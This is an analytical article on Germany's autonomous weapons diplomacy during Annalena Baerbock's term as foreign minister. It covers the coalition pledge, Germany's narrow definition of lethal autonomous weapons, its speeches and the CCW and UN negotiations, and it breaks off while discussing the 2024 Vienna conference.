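# Annalena Baerbock as German Foreign Minister and autonomous weapons policy, 2021–2025

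## What did the coalition promise, and which weapons did the promise cover?

Annalena Baerbock of the Green party was Germany's foreign minister from December 2021 to May 2025. She headed the Federal Foreign Office, which leads Germany's arms control diplomacy, in a government her party had formed with the Social Democrats (SPD) and the liberal Free Democrats (FDP). In their coalition agreement, the three parties promised to work for the international outlawing of certain autonomous weapons, though the promise covered far fewer weapons than a reader might expect.

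The International Committee of the Red Cross broadly defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Frank Sauer, a political scientist at the Bundeswehr University in Munich, explained the idea to the German parliament, the Bundestag, using the targeting cycle: finding, fixing, tracking, selecting and engaging a target, then assessing the result. On this understanding, which Sauer notes the United States shares, a weapon is fully autonomous if it goes through the whole cycle without human control after activation. The usual term at the United Nations is lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS). States have never agreed on what it means, as the Secretary-General recorded in *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024), a UN collection of their views.

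The talks take place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty for restricting or banning weapons that cause excessive suffering. Its members have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014, and since 2017 in a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) that includes every member state. They decide by consensus, so a few governments can block an agreement. Dahlmann, Hoffberger-Pippan and Wachs thought a new binding protocol rather unlikely, partly because the United States and Russia opposed one (*Autonome Waffensysteme und menschliche Kontrolle*, 2021).

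### Two sentences in the coalition agreement

*Mehr Fortschritt wagen* (2021), the coalition agreement between the SPD, Bündnis 90/Die Grünen and the FDP, addresses autonomous weapons in a passage on disarmament (p. 145). The parties first reject lethal autonomous weapons systems that are wholly removed from human control ("Letale Autonome Waffensysteme, die vollständig der Verfügung des Menschen entzogen sind, lehnen wir ab"). *Verfügung*, translated here as "control", is closer to "disposal", the power to decide what happens with a thing. The parties then promise, "we are actively advancing their international proscription" ("Deren internationale Ächtung treiben wir aktiv voran").

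In the text just before the promise, the parties committed to bringing armed drones more firmly into international control regimes, and just after it they announced early arms control initiatives for several technologies, including AI. Four pages later they agreed to arm the Bundeswehr's own drones under binding and transparent conditions, so they did not object to unmanned weapons as such.

The previous government, of Christian Democrats and Social Democrats, had made a similar pledge in its 2018 coalition agreement. It rejected "Autonome Waffensysteme, die der Verfügung des Menschen entzogen sind" (autonomous weapon systems that are outside human control) and said it wanted to proscribe them worldwide ("weltweit ächten"). In August 2022 three members of the Left Party, Al-Dailami, Hunko and Nastić, quoted the older wording in their written questions to the government, *Internationale Ächtung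 autonomer Waffensysteme*, and asked why the new coalition had added "letal" (lethal) and "vollständig" (wholly). They objected that "vollständig" left a great deal to interpretation, since nobody had defined how autonomous a system must be to count as wholly outside human control.

"Letal" (lethal) may have changed little. The capital letters in "Letale Autonome Waffensysteme" suggest that the drafters were borrowing the UN's term, which is disputed because some states hold that lethality depends on how a force uses a weapon, not on its design. "Vollständig" (fully) matters more because, on paper, it exempts every weapon over which people keep some control. But officials had been reading the older text that way for years. *Regulierung von Autonomen Waffensystemen* (Bundesregierung, 2018), a reply to questions from the Greens, then in opposition, covered only conceivable future weapons "gänzlich"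 (entirely) removed from human decision over life and death. It expressly left out systems with autonomous partial functions, such as those for mine clearance or protecting troops. The 2021 wording was therefore narrower than that of 2018, but the policy behind it was probably much the same.

The verb also changed. The coalition parties stated a worldwide proscription as their aim in 2018, whereas in 2021 they promised to work towards one, which is an easier promise to keep.

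### Why *Ächtung* need not mean a treaty

*Ächtung* comes from the medieval *Acht*, the sentence that put a person outside the protection of the law. In modern political German it covers outlawing, proscribing and stigmatising, whether through a treaty or a declaration that makes a weapon disreputable. Dahlmann and colleagues pointed out that the wording of the 2018 pledge did not require a legally binding ban.

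The diplomacy of the time fits that reading. In 2018 the German government told the Greens that the CCW states were too far apart to achieve an international *Ächtung*. It proposed starting with a non-binding political declaration setting out the principle of effective human control over all future weapons, followed by transparency measures and a military code of conduct. *Ächtung* remained the stated goal, but all the steps towards it were voluntary.

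By the third year of Baerbock's term, the government supported a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons, in the form of an additional CCW protocol. It stated this position in *Zur internationalen Ächtung autonomer Waffensysteme*, a reply that the Foreign Office sent on behalf of the whole government on 15 May 2024. This went further than the coalition agreement required, so judging the pledge by whether a treaty exists applies a stricter standard than the three parties set themselves.

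### Who fills in the details

The coalition agreement's two sentences on autonomous weapons cannot tell diplomats what to accept in a negotiation. The Foreign Office leads the German delegation in Geneva, which also includes the Defence Ministry. *Autonome Waffensysteme und menschliche Kontrolle* (Dahlmann 2023), a written statement for a Bundestag hearing on arms control, described the German position as a combination of what the two ministries contributed. Dahlmann, who heads the Berlin office of a Hamburg peace research institute, added that there was essentially no broader national guidance beyond the two sentences in the coalition agreement.

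Other countries had done more of this work at home. The US Defense Department had issued a directive on autonomy in weapons in 2012 and updated it in 2023. France had a long report from an ethics commission, and a committee of the British House of Lords was looking into the subject. Dahlmann did not necessarily agree with these documents, but valued them because parliament and the public could take a position on them. In Germany, arms companies were largely deciding for themselves what role people would have in the systems they designed. Dahlmann asked for a national concept of human control as a red line for such projects. The Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a foundation close to the Christian Democrats, likewise argued that a clear official position would give Germany more influence in the CCW.

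Some of that guidance has since appeared. In *Nationale und internationale Regulierung bei dem Einsatz von KI-Technologie* (2026), a reply from the federal government that followed Baerbock's, the Defence Ministry pointed to an AI concept of 46 pages plus annexes. During most of her term, the fullest public account of what Germany meant was in papers it wrote for other states.

### Germany's definition, condition by condition

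The most detailed of these is Germany's May 2024 submission for the Secretary-General's collection of views. Its definition of LAWS has several parts, joined by "while", "in addition" and "and", so a weapon has to meet all of them.

Germany's definition first requires that the system be able, once activated, to "identify, select, track and apply force to targets". This requirement is close to the Red Cross's definition and on its own would cover much the same weapons, but Germany added further requirements.

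The system must also act "outside human control and a responsible chain of command". This condition is hard to meet, because a commander normally orders the use of an army's weapons. Dahlmann and colleagues report that some lawyers consider this commander answerable for the lawfulness of an attack whatever the weapon. On that view, hardly any weapon in the hands of a regular army would ever be outside a responsible chain of command. Dahlmann and colleagues reply that holding a commander responsible makes sense only if the commander could foresee what the weapon would do, in which case an unpredictable weapon might meet the condition. The German text does not settle which view is right.

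Germany's definition also requires that the system "not allow for further human intervention". The Red Cross definition covers weapons that do not need human intervention after activation, even if they allow it. A drone that attacks on its own but can be called back by an operator is therefore an autonomous weapon under the Red Cross definition but not under Germany's.

Finally, the systems must be capable of "setting their own objectives or modifying their initial programme or mission framework", with no possibility of a human validating the change. The Red Cross's definition has no such requirement. It covers weapons that pick their own targets, whether or not they can also pick their own missions.

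Germany then added an exception for certain defensive systems, naming the American-built Patriot air defence missile. It argued that such systems "can and must" be able to work without human intervention after activation, because very fast targets leave no time for it, and that this raises no legal or ethical problem. The submission classes these systems as automatic rather than autonomous, on the ground that their algorithms are deterministic, whereas autonomous systems rely on calculations of probability. Several other states made a similar argument. The German government had already drawn a similar distinction in 2018, when it told parliament that the Bundeswehr owned no autonomous or even partly autonomous weapons, only remotely operated and automated ones.

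The exception is odd because a Patriot battery, which has a crew and a commander and does not choose its own missions, would fall outside the definition of LAWS anyway. The label "automatic" matters for the rules Germany wants for weapons with autonomous functions, which it would regulate but not ban. A merely automatic system may escape those rules as well. The German government also separated automated from autonomous functions in 2026. It wanted to ban fully autonomous weapons beyond human control and to regulate weapons with autonomous functions under human control, and it mentioned no rules for weapons with automated functions.

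Dahlmann and colleagues also judge air defence leniently, but for a different reason. They accept that MANTIS, a German short-range air defence system, is an autonomous weapon in the Red Cross's sense, but argue that in many settings it is under sufficient human control, even in the mode without human intervention. This approach has the advantage of not depending on the type of software. They warned that technology is a poor criterion for a ban because it changes over time, and an air defence system that one day recognises its targets by machine learning would lose its German exemption even if its crew did nothing differently.

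### The framework of human control and the two tiers

What keeps a weapon on the permitted side, in Germany's view, is a "framework of human control". The phrase is broader than a person with a finger on a button. It takes in everything that prepares and limits the decision to use force, both in a weapon's design and in its use. ("Control by design" and "control in use" were also the terms of an international expert panel that the Foreign Office had funded.)

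According to the 2024 submission, design measures include methods for reducing unintended bias in the data and technical safeguards such as self-destruction or self-deactivation. Before a weapon enters service, it must pass the legal review required by Article 36 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions. Operators need enough training to predict and explain what the system will do. Rules of engagement define how a commander may use it, and the chain of command must keep its use within limits on duration, area, type of target and scale. There must also be a procedure for reporting possible violations of international humanitarian law (the law of armed conflict).

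How much control is enough depends on the weapon and the situation. For example, Dahlmann and colleagues write that a system that shoots down missiles over the open sea probably needs less supervision than one meant to stop combatants from crossing a land border. They also report that the German delegation did not consider constant physical control strictly necessary, as long as the operator understood the system and its surroundings well enough to trust it to act as intended. The 2024 wording sounds stricter. It says humans must be "continuously able to exercise control", which is hard to reconcile with weapons whose radio link an enemy can jam.

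On this basis Germany supports the two-tier approach, which the German government says it launched with like-minded partners. The first tier is a legally binding ban on developing, fielding or deploying LAWS that cannot comply with international humanitarian law. The second tier would regulate other weapons with autonomous functions so that people retain control of them. Both would come from the expert group in Geneva, which has a mandate to work out elements of an instrument by the CCW's 2026 review conference.

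Germany asked for a binding instrument to prohibit the weapons in the upper tier, but did not specify the legal form of the regulations for the lower tier. It also describes the upper-tier weapons as "ipso facto prohibited", meaning already unlawful. A treaty banning them would be worth having because it would confirm existing law and extend it clearly to development. But it would take away few weapons, so most of the practical effect would have to come from the regulations.

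### Three weapons and two definitions

Three cases show how much the definitions differ. The cases are the author's own illustrations, and only the verdict on Patriot comes from a government.

In one hypothetical case, a crew switches a Patriot battery to automatic mode, and it detects incoming missiles and fires at them without further human approval. In a second, a commander launches a loitering munition (an armed drone that circles an area, finds a target and destroys itself in striking it) to search an area five kilometres square for tanks for thirty minutes, and it finds one and dives without human confirmation. In a third, a drone sent to watch a road ranks a headquarters in the next valley as a more important target and attacks it, and nobody could have checked the change or recalled the drone.

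| | Patriot in automatic mode | Loitering munition in a bounded area | System that sets its own objectives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selects and attacks targets after activation | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Acts outside human control and the chain of command | No | No | Yes |
| Allows no further human intervention | No | Depends on the radio link | Yes |
| Sets or changes its own mission without validation | No | No | Yes |
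| **Autonomous weapon for the Red Cross** | **Yes** | **Yes** | **Yes** |
| **LAWS for Germany** | **No** | **No** | **Yes** |

Even without a radio link, the loitering munition stays outside the German ban because the commander fixed the area, the time and the type of target, which are the limits that Germany's framework prescribes. It would instead fall under the regulations, but it might not meet their requirement that people be continuously able to exercise control.

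The government soon faced a similar case. Germany was paying for 4,000 AI-guided strike drones for Ukraine, which the German company Helsing had developed with a Ukrainian partner. Relying on press reports, members of the far-right AfD said the drones found targets and dived on them without a further order, and asked whether they were LAWS. The Bundesregierung's *Zum möglichen Einsatz von KI-Drohnen aus deutscher Ko-Produktion in der Ukraine* (2025) answered that they were not, because they were not wholly removed from human control. In the same reply, the government cited Ukraine's security in declining to state whether the drones could choose between several targets or whether a person could break off an attack. The secrecy is understandable in wartime, but outsiders therefore lack the facts they would need to check the government's answer.

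### The objection that the definition hardly applies

The government's reply to the opposition Left Party's 2022 questions (Bundestag document 20/3631) described lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) as weapons subject to "keinem Rahmen menschlicher Kontrolle", no framework of human control. By April 2024, several of the same members had joined a breakaway group around Sahra Wagenknecht. That month, Al-Dailami, Nastić and colleagues complained in *Zur internationalen Ächtung autonomer Waffensysteme* that the earlier reply had gaps. By their account, the government had refused to comment on the coalition's pledge on the grounds that a coalition agreement is not an official government document.

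They objected mainly to the definition, arguing that it could hardly be applied in practice and that the government had never explained it in technical terms. They saw the question of whether a weapon is under no framework of human control as more philosophical than technical, and thought such formulas did the cause of a ban more harm than good. They asked whether any existing weapon met the definition and at what technical point a weapon with autonomous functions becomes a LAWS. They also asked about a weapon whose attack people could only start or abort with a so-called kill switch.

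The federal government answered all of this in two sentences, referring the members to its earlier reply and stating that, to its knowledge, no weapons meeting the definition exist. It did not mention the kill switch, but Germany's submission to the UN that same month suggests that a weapon a person can still stop is not a LAWS, because it allows further intervention.

By the government's own account, no existing weapon met its definition. Its critics had not claimed this, and in 2022 Al-Dailami and colleagues had cited reports of fully autonomous attacks, including a UN report on Turkish Kargu-2 drones in Libya. The lack of existing weapons need not count against a ban, since a preventive ban is meant to come before the weapon. The CCW's protocol against blinding lasers, which the Greens had cited as a model in 2018, is a precedent. The comparison is limited, though, because an inspector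 could recognise a blinding laser and an army might want one. Germany's definition describes a weapon that does not follow orders and cannot be stopped, and Dahlmann and colleagues observe that commanders have their own reasons to avoid weapons whose effects they cannot control.

The government went further on research funding. In response to a question in 2024, it said that it funds no projects with a fully autonomous chain from recognising a target to engaging it. That test contains no reference to weapons that choose their own missions, and it is much closer to the Red Cross's idea of an autonomous weapon than the definition Germany was defending abroad.

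## What did Baerbock herself say about autonomous weapons?

Baerbock's own statements are far less technical than the papers her ministry wrote. The fullest known statement is three sentences in a speech she gave to the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva on 27 February 2023. The Conference is a forum of 65 states that deals mostly with nuclear weapons. It is separate from the CCW, which hosts the talks on autonomous weapons.

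### The Geneva speech of February 2023

Baerbock (2023), in *Speech by Foreign Minister Annalena Baerbock at the Conference on Disarmament*, first answered people who asked how Germany could call for arms control while arming Ukraine. She argued that both policies served the same goal, a world where common rules, not brute force, guide relations between states. She said, "Arms control does not contradict our deterrence and defence. It complements it." She therefore saw the war as a reason to do more for arms control.

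NATO had adopted the same idea in its 2022 Strategic Concept, as the German Federal Foreign Office noted in its *2023 Annual Disarmament Report* (2024). The idea is a reasonable answer to the charge of hypocrisy, but it settles little about particular weapons. Two policies with a common purpose can still conflict, for instance when an army wants a drone for its defence that a new rule would restrict. Baerbock did not discuss such a case. Her ministry was also more pessimistic than she was about what arms control could achieve. In an article on the trip, *Promoting international law and a rules-based order* (2023), it wrote that the war had blocked further development of the arms control architecture for the foreseeable future.

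She then made four points. She began with existing treaties, above all New START, which limits American and Russian nuclear arsenals. President Putin had announced the week before that he would suspend it. Second, she addressed Iran, citing reports of uranium enriched to 84 percent, and North Korea's missile tests. Third, she discussed the risks of new technologies. She ended with humanitarian arms control, which restricts weapons because of what they do to people, especially civilians. Here she spoke at length about landmines in Angola and Colombia and called on the remaining states to join the Ottawa Convention, which bans anti-personnel mines.

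Baerbock raised autonomous weapons under new technologies, after discussing cyberattacks on hospitals, airports and power grids. She warned that artificial intelligence could create fully autonomous weapon systems, and that "killer robots" could shoot at "tanks, planes or other targets without human control". She asked for "clear rules for responsible behaviour" and said new weapons "must be ultimately controlled by humans – not by algorithms".

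She did not mention the CCW or any ban or treaty on these weapons. On landmines, by contrast, she asked governments to ratify a specific convention. "Responsible behaviour" is a phrase from space and cyber diplomacy, where states often try to agree on conduct because they cannot agree on what to prohibit. Clear rules can be legally binding, so her wording was as compatible with a ban as with a voluntary code.

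The passage is also hard to match with Germany's narrow definition of lethal autonomous weapons systems. A listener would probably think that machines that shoot at planes without human control include an air defence battery in automatic mode, which Germany exempts. "Ultimately controlled" is also a weaker standard than the one her government proposed in its submission to the UN the following year, that people be continuously able to exercise control. Single words in a general speech can't support much interpretation, but these show how little the speech committed her to a position in the negotiations.

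### What Heiko Maas had asked for

Her predecessor, the Social Democrat Heiko Maas, had been much blunter. When he opened a conference in Berlin on arms control and new technology on 15 March 2019, he too named four areas for action, but put autonomous weapons at the top. In *Speech by Federal Foreign Minister Heiko Maas at the conference 2019 Capturing Technology*, Maas (2019) said that killer robots entirely beyond human control were an attack on human dignity and on the heart of the German constitution. He also argued on practical grounds that fully autonomous weapons could be manipulated or miscalculate, and would almost inevitably lead to arms races and to "flash wars", in which machines escalate a conflict automatically.

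Maas considered this a red line. He wanted to establish the principle of effective human control internationally, which he called "a major step towards the global prohibition of fully autonomous weapons". Baerbock's Geneva speech mentions human control but not a prohibition, and it doesn't make the moral argument. She presented the rules she wanted as a way to ensure security.

Maas's diplomacy was more modest than his language. Reuters (2019) reported a week after the conference that he was pushing for a non-binding declaration rather than a global ban. The Cyprus Mail's *World must keep lethal weapons under human control, Germany says* reported that Mary Wareham of Human Rights Watch, who coordinated the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, urged Germany to seek negotiations on a treaty. Jody Williams, who won the Nobel Peace Prize for her work against landmines, told reporters in Berlin that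 Germany could not "lead from the rear".

In November 2019 the CCW states adopted guiding principles on autonomous weapons, including on human responsibility and the application of international law. "Killer robots must never become a reality", Maas declared in a statement that the German Federal Foreign Office published as *Foreign Minister Maas on agreement of guiding principles* (2019). He still named a worldwide ban on fully autonomous lethal weapons as the goal and admitted that the principles fell well short of it. He had also raised the subject at a meeting of more than 50 foreign ministers in New York that September. By April 2020 he was asking for more than a declaration, and called for "binding international standards on LAWS" in *Video message by Federal Foreign Minister Heiko Maas to the Berlin Forum* (Maas, 2020).

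The different occasions partly explain the contrast between the two ministers' speeches. Maas was addressing a conference about new weapons technology in peacetime Germany, and Baerbock a nuclear forum during a European war. But German policy moved in the opposite direction from the speeches. Maas spoke of prohibition while his diplomats worked on a voluntary text. Under Baerbock, the government came to support a binding CCW protocol, which she did not mention in Geneva.

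### Her foreword, and speeches without the subject

Baerbock returned to autonomous weapons in her signed foreword to the *Jahresabrüstungsbericht 2023*, the German government's annual disarmament report, published in April 2024. She listed lethal autonomous weapons systems among new dangers, alongside artificial intelligence in cyberspace and an arms race in outer space. She wrote that the world needed "internationale Verhaltensregeln" (international rules of conduct) for new technologies and that the government was working hard on them. Even then, her wording was softer than the official position, since the government told the Bundestag in May that it supported a legally binding instrument.

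The introduction to the report credits Baerbock with things she had not said. The Foreign Office also sent the report to parliament, without her foreword, as *Bericht der Bundesregierung zum Stand der Bemühungen um Rüstungskontrolle, Abrüstung und Nichtverbreitung* (2024). The introduction describes "new approaches" she had set out in Geneva, but lists five points where she had made four. The five include universal agreements on the military use of weapon systems with autonomous functions, and the *Ächtung* of certain weapons that cannot comply with international humanitarian law. She had proposed neither in those terms in Geneva. Officials attached these government positions to her speech a year later, so quoting them as hers would make her sound more specific than she was.

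The ministry's English summary of the report translates *Ächtung* here as "banning", so the Foreign Office was willing to use the stronger English word, although the German does not require it. However, the sentence does not name autonomous weapons, and the fifth approach also deals with small arms and ammunition.

Elsewhere, Baerbock did not mention autonomous weapons, even where the subject would have fitted. *Statement by Foreign Minister Annalena Baerbock prior to her trip to Geneva* (Baerbock, 2023) defends disarmament talks in general terms but does not mention new weapons. In New York that September, she devoted an arms control speech entirely to a proposed treaty against producing fissile material, the explosive in nuclear weapons (*Speech by Foreign Minister Baerbock at the High-Level Event*, 2023). Given the event's title, the omission of autonomous weapons from that speech is unsurprising.

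A year later, Baerbock mentioned neither autonomous weapons nor artificial intelligence in her speech to the UN General Assembly on 26 September 2024 (Baerbock, 2024, *Speech by Foreign Minister Annalena Baerbock at the 79th General Debate*). She spoke mainly about Gaza, Ukraine, reform of the UN and women's rights. She also praised the Pact for the Future, a UN agreement that Germany and Namibia had steered through more than two years of negotiations. This omission is more telling because the Pact contains a commitment on lethal autonomous weapons. She could have cited that commitment as an achievement of her own diplomats, but she chose to celebrate the agreement as a victory for cooperation.

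Two of these five texts from her time as minister mention autonomous weapons, each in a few lines, so the subject was not a fixed part of her speeches on disarmament or world order. The five texts are a small part of what she said in three and a half years in office, and her interviews and Bundestag speeches may contain more. The texts also don't show how much she pressed the issue in private.

### The feminist foreign policy guidelines

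Baerbock's feminist foreign policy, one of her best-known projects, might have given her a reason to say more. In March 2023 the Foreign Office published guidelines for the policy, which sought to strengthen the rights, resources and representation of women and marginalised groups. Elvin Çetin and Jennifer Menninger argue in *Feministische Außenpolitik in der Praxis*, a policy paper from November 2024, that several of the guidelines bear on autonomous weapons. Çetin works for the DFG-VK, Germany's oldest peace organisation, and Menninger belongs to the German section of the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom (WILPF).

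According to Çetin and Menninger, guideline 1 commits the ministry to humanitarian arms control. This includes protecting civilians, especially vulnerable groups, from indiscriminate violence and everyone from inhumane weapons. Under guideline 5, the use of AI should be fair to all genders and free of discrimination, and guideline 10 commits the ministry to including civil society in making policy. Çetin and Menninger argue that autonomous weapons can count as inhumane because it is hard to say who controls them and who is responsible for them. The ministry could dispute this reading if it trusts its own framework of human control.

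The link to discrimination is more concrete. Bias can enter a computer model when developers collect and clean the data, choose the algorithm or put it to use. A weapon with facial recognition might then pick the wrong person because of skin colour or facial features. The paper also cites a fear that such systems could mistake people with disabilities for a threat, since a machine does not understand the social setting. It calls for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, as does the Red Cross. By contrast, the targets Baerbock named in Geneva were tanks and planes.

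Çetin and Menninger mainly criticize Germany's May 2024 submission to the UN for mentioning neither the guidelines nor Security Council Resolution 1325 on women, peace and security. They also find its treatment of bias very general, although Germany had recently joined nine other states in a CCW working paper on the subject. They think Canada did better because it named both feminist foreign policy and Resolution 1325 as foundations for its ethical thinking about these weapons.

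The Canadian comparison partly undermines the criticism. According to the paper, Germany supported a legally binding instrument and Canada did not. If the aim is a treaty, Germany did more by supporting one than Canada did by using feminist language. The paper also acknowledges that Spain and France, which had feminist foreign policies too, were more reticent than Germany.

The charge that the guidelines did not change the substance is stronger. The submission has no detailed section on ethical concerns or human rights, and Germany did not ask for a ban on weapons that target people. A month earlier, the government had told parliament that feminist foreign policy strengthened humanitarian and gender-sensitive arms control. Baerbock's foreword also kept feminist foreign policy separate from autonomous weapons. She applied the policy to the role of women in disarmament negotiations and to the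 child victims of landmines, and mentioned autonomous weapons in a different paragraph, among technological risks. The Foreign Office does not appear to have answered the two groups in public.

WILPF had already had the chance to raise the matter with Baerbock directly, at a meeting on 27 August 2024. In a two-page paper on disarmament prepared for the meeting, *Aide-Mémoire aus Anlass des Gesprächs mit Außenministerin Annalena Baerbock* (2024), WILPF Germany asked for a ban on autonomous weapons along the lines of the Stop Killer Robots campaign. The expert group on these weapons was due to meet in Geneva that same week, but the request came last, after demands that Germany join the treaty banning nuclear weapons, remove American nuclear weapons from its soil and pass a stricter arms export law. Neither side seems to have published Baerbock's answer.

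### As President of the General Assembly

Baerbock became President of the UN General Assembly in September 2025, four months after leaving the ministry. The position is prominent but has little power. The president chairs the Assembly on behalf of all its members, so she has reason to be careful on issues that divide them.

Baerbock now spoke often about artificial intelligence. At the launch of a UN dialogue on governing AI on 25 September, Baerbock (2025), in *Remarks by the President of the General Assembly*, discussed biased hiring, deepfakes, the concentration of the industry and its energy demand, but did not mention weapons. The UN published her other speeches that autumn under the same title. At a meeting on nuclear disarmament the next day, she asked what would happen if artificial intelligence accelerated decisions, "leaving no room for human restraint". Maas had earlier expressed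 a similar worry about flash wars, though Baerbock was talking about nuclear weapons. Closing the general debate on 29 September, she said she wanted humanity to use AI "in a controlled manner" and gave deepfakes as her example of the risks.

Baerbock's most obvious opportunity to discuss autonomous weapons came on 8 October, when she opened the session of the UN General Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament. She told delegates that emerging technologies "from artificial intelligence to cyber capabilities" were reshaping security, and asked them to adapt old commitments to new realities. She named the treaties on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and on landmines, but did not mention autonomous weapons. The committee later recommended a resolution on them, which the Assembly adopted on 1 December, according to the United Nations.

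Baerbock came a little closer to the subject in 2026, when she stressed at the AI for Good summit that the spread of AI must be accompanied by protection of international humanitarian law, according to GZERO Media's *Annalena Baerbock* (2026). The summary's examples are education in crisis zones and communications during conflict, so she may have been thinking more of keeping schools and networks running in wartime than of restricting weapons.

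## What did Germany do in Geneva, New York, Vienna and the REAIM summits?

While Baerbock was minister, Germany endorsed the main voluntary texts on military artificial intelligence and helped write several proposals on autonomous weapons. It did not join a 2022 statement calling for a ban on unpredictable weapons or endorse the conclusions of the Vienna conference. Throughout, it wanted any treaty to come from the CCW in Geneva, where every member has to agree. Officials did most of this work, so it is better evidence of the government's policy than of Baerbock's own views.

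None of these texts is legally binding:

| Date | Text or meeting | What Germany did |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Working paper with France, Geneva | Co-wrote it |
| 11 March 2022 | Statement by 23 states, Geneva | Did not join |
| 2022 | Working paper by seven states, Geneva | Co-wrote it |
| 2023 | REAIM Call to Action, The Hague | Endorsed it |
| 2023 | US-led Political Declaration | Endorsed it |
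| 2023–April 2024 | Meetings in Trinidad and Tobago, Manila and Sierra Leone | Reportedly sent no official delegation |
| 22 December 2023 | General Assembly resolution 78/241 | Co-sponsored it and voted for it |
| 29–30 April 2024 | Vienna conference | Gave a statement, but had not endorsed the outcome by November 2024 |
| September 2024 | REAIM Blueprint for Action, Seoul | Endorsed it |
| 22 September 2024 | Pact for the Future, New York | Led the negotiations with Namibia |
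| 2 December 2024 | General Assembly resolution 79/62 | Welcomed it |
| February 2025 | Paris Declaration on human control | Endorsed it |

### Geneva

Germany's closest partner in Geneva was France. In 2021, before Baerbock took office, the two countries gave the expert group a joint working paper that distinguished weapons operating wholly outside human control from weapons with some autonomous functions. The Stiftung Wissenschaft und Politik, a Berlin institute that advises the government and parliament, suggested that Germany could build a national position on this distinction (SWP (2022)). The joint paper also proposed a group of technical experts to advise the diplomats. Both governments still supported the idea in 2024, when they sent their views to the United Nations.

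The CCW's five-yearly Review Conference ended on 17 December 2021, days after Baerbock became minister. Hertwig (2022) reported that the attempt to regulate autonomous weapons had failed because Russia and the United States resisted it.

Russia, which had just invaded Ukraine, boycotted the next session in March 2022. The expert group met only informally from 9 to 11 March (United Nations, 2022). Hoffberger-Pippan, Vohs and Köhler (2022) report in *Das Scheitern der VN-Expertengespräche zu autonomen Waffensystemen* that some governments were already saying in private that the talks had failed.

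On the last of those days, 23 states called on the group to work together to prohibit autonomous weapons that are not predictable or controllable enough to meet legal requirements. Germany was not among them. Al-Dailami and colleagues asked the government why, and described this as a refusal to sign.

The statement's wording may explain the decision, since Germany defines LAWS much more narrowly. A drone that a commander launches but whose behaviour nobody can predict well could fall under the 23 states' ban but not Germany's. Germany does want weapons to be predictable, but mainly through regulation rather than a ban.

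The same year, Germany proposed an alternative in a working paper with Finland, France, the Netherlands, Norway, Spain and Sweden. The paper, which Dahlmann (2023) cited in the statement to the Bundestag on arms control, developed the Franco-German distinction into what became known as the two-tier approach. It did not commit even the states that wrote it, but it gave Germany a group to work with. By April 2025, Germany was coordinating the positions of several states in what it called the "so-called two-tier group" (Germany, 2025).

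Germany's support for an additional CCW protocol, which it set out in May 2024, was its most ambitious position in Geneva. France also backed a protocol and described its contents more fully. Its protocol would have contained both the prohibitions and the regulations, including legal reviews, risk assessments and training, and would have encouraged states to exchange good practice voluntarily. Germany mentioned only the prohibition in describing the protocol.

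A protocol would legally bind only the states that accept it. Hertwig counted 125 parties to the Convention in July 2022, but only 96 to its protocol on explosive remnants of war. Even if the Geneva talks had produced a protocol, it would therefore not automatically have bound Russia or the United States.

In a working paper for the CCW's annual meeting in November 2024, Germany (2024) remained optimistic, seeing "broad agreement on substance" about human control, whatever words governments used for it. But the Secretary-General's summary of states' views that summer suggests they disagreed about more than wording. Many states stressed human control, but the summary also records the view that a focus on "meaningful human control" was not useful and that no single standard would be appropriate.

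### New York

In the General Assembly, a majority can adopt a resolution even if a few governments object, but resolutions on disarmament are recommendations and do not bind states.

The Assembly adopted its first resolution on autonomous weapons, 78/241, on 22 December 2023. According to Çetin and Menninger, 152 states, including Germany, voted for it, four voted against and eleven abstained. Germany said it had been among the first co-sponsors. The resolution asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views and report on them, but did not prohibit or regulate any weapon.

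Germany gave the state of the Geneva talks as the reason for its sponsorship. It wrote that there could be "no further delay" if the expert group was to deliver results, and hoped that the report would "reinvigorate" the debate in the CCW. It was using the General Assembly to put pressure on the Geneva talks, and did not present the Assembly as a place to negotiate a treaty.

Germany's response to the following year's resolution, 79/62, fits this pattern. The Assembly called on the expert group to finish its work preferably by the end of 2025, and arranged two days of informal consultations in New York that year. The consultations were open to all UN members, the Red Cross, campaigners, scientists and industry. They could consider proposals that the expert group had not discussed in detail, but the resolution also required them to support the group's mandate. They were to take place after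 one of the group's meetings, if possible.

This was a compromise between governments that wanted to move the talks and governments that wanted to keep them in Geneva. In its November 2024 paper, Germany welcomed the fact that the resolution "underlines the centrality of the GGE", which meets in Geneva, and thanked Austria and the co-sponsors for listening to the many states that had asked for this. The wording of the thanks suggests that Germany was not a co-sponsor itself, but does not prove it.

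Germany was more prominent that season on a broader resolution, 79/239, as a member of its core group of sponsors. The resolution dealt with artificial intelligence in the military domain, which includes logistics, intelligence and planning as well as weapons, and requested another report on states' views.

Germany's role in the Pact for the Future is harder to judge. Germany and Namibia steered the pact, which all UN members adopted on 22 September 2024. According to Çetin and Menninger, the first draft urged states to create a legally binding instrument quickly and to regulate all other autonomous weapons. In the final version, states agreed only to press ahead with discussions in the existing framework and to develop an instrument without deciding in advance what kind. Çetin and Menninger found the change alarming and took it as a sign that the more progressive countries had lost the argument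 even with Germany and Namibia in charge.

The change is weak evidence of what Germany wanted, because countries that lead such negotiations have to find a text that everyone will accept. Germany and Namibia's first draft contained the stronger clause, so they were evidently willing to propose it to the other members. But the final wording sent the subject back to Geneva, where Germany thought it belonged, so Germany had less reason than Austria or Mexico to fight for the original.

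### Vienna and the regional meetings

Austria held the largest conference yet on autonomous weapons on 29 and 30 April 2024. According to Austria, more than 1,000 people attended, including delegates from 144 states. The foreign ministers of Austria, Bangladesh, Costa Rica, Albania and Sierra Leone spoke on the high-level panels, and Norway sent a state secretary.

Reaching Critical Will's *Statements from the 2024 Vienna Conference on Autonomous Weapon Systems* names no German politician among the speakers. Frank Sauer, who had also advised the Bundestag, took part as an academic in a panel on human control. Germany delivered a national statement in the general discussion, but the list identifies the speaker only as "Ms." The visiting ministers sat on the panels, so she was probably an official and not Baerbock.

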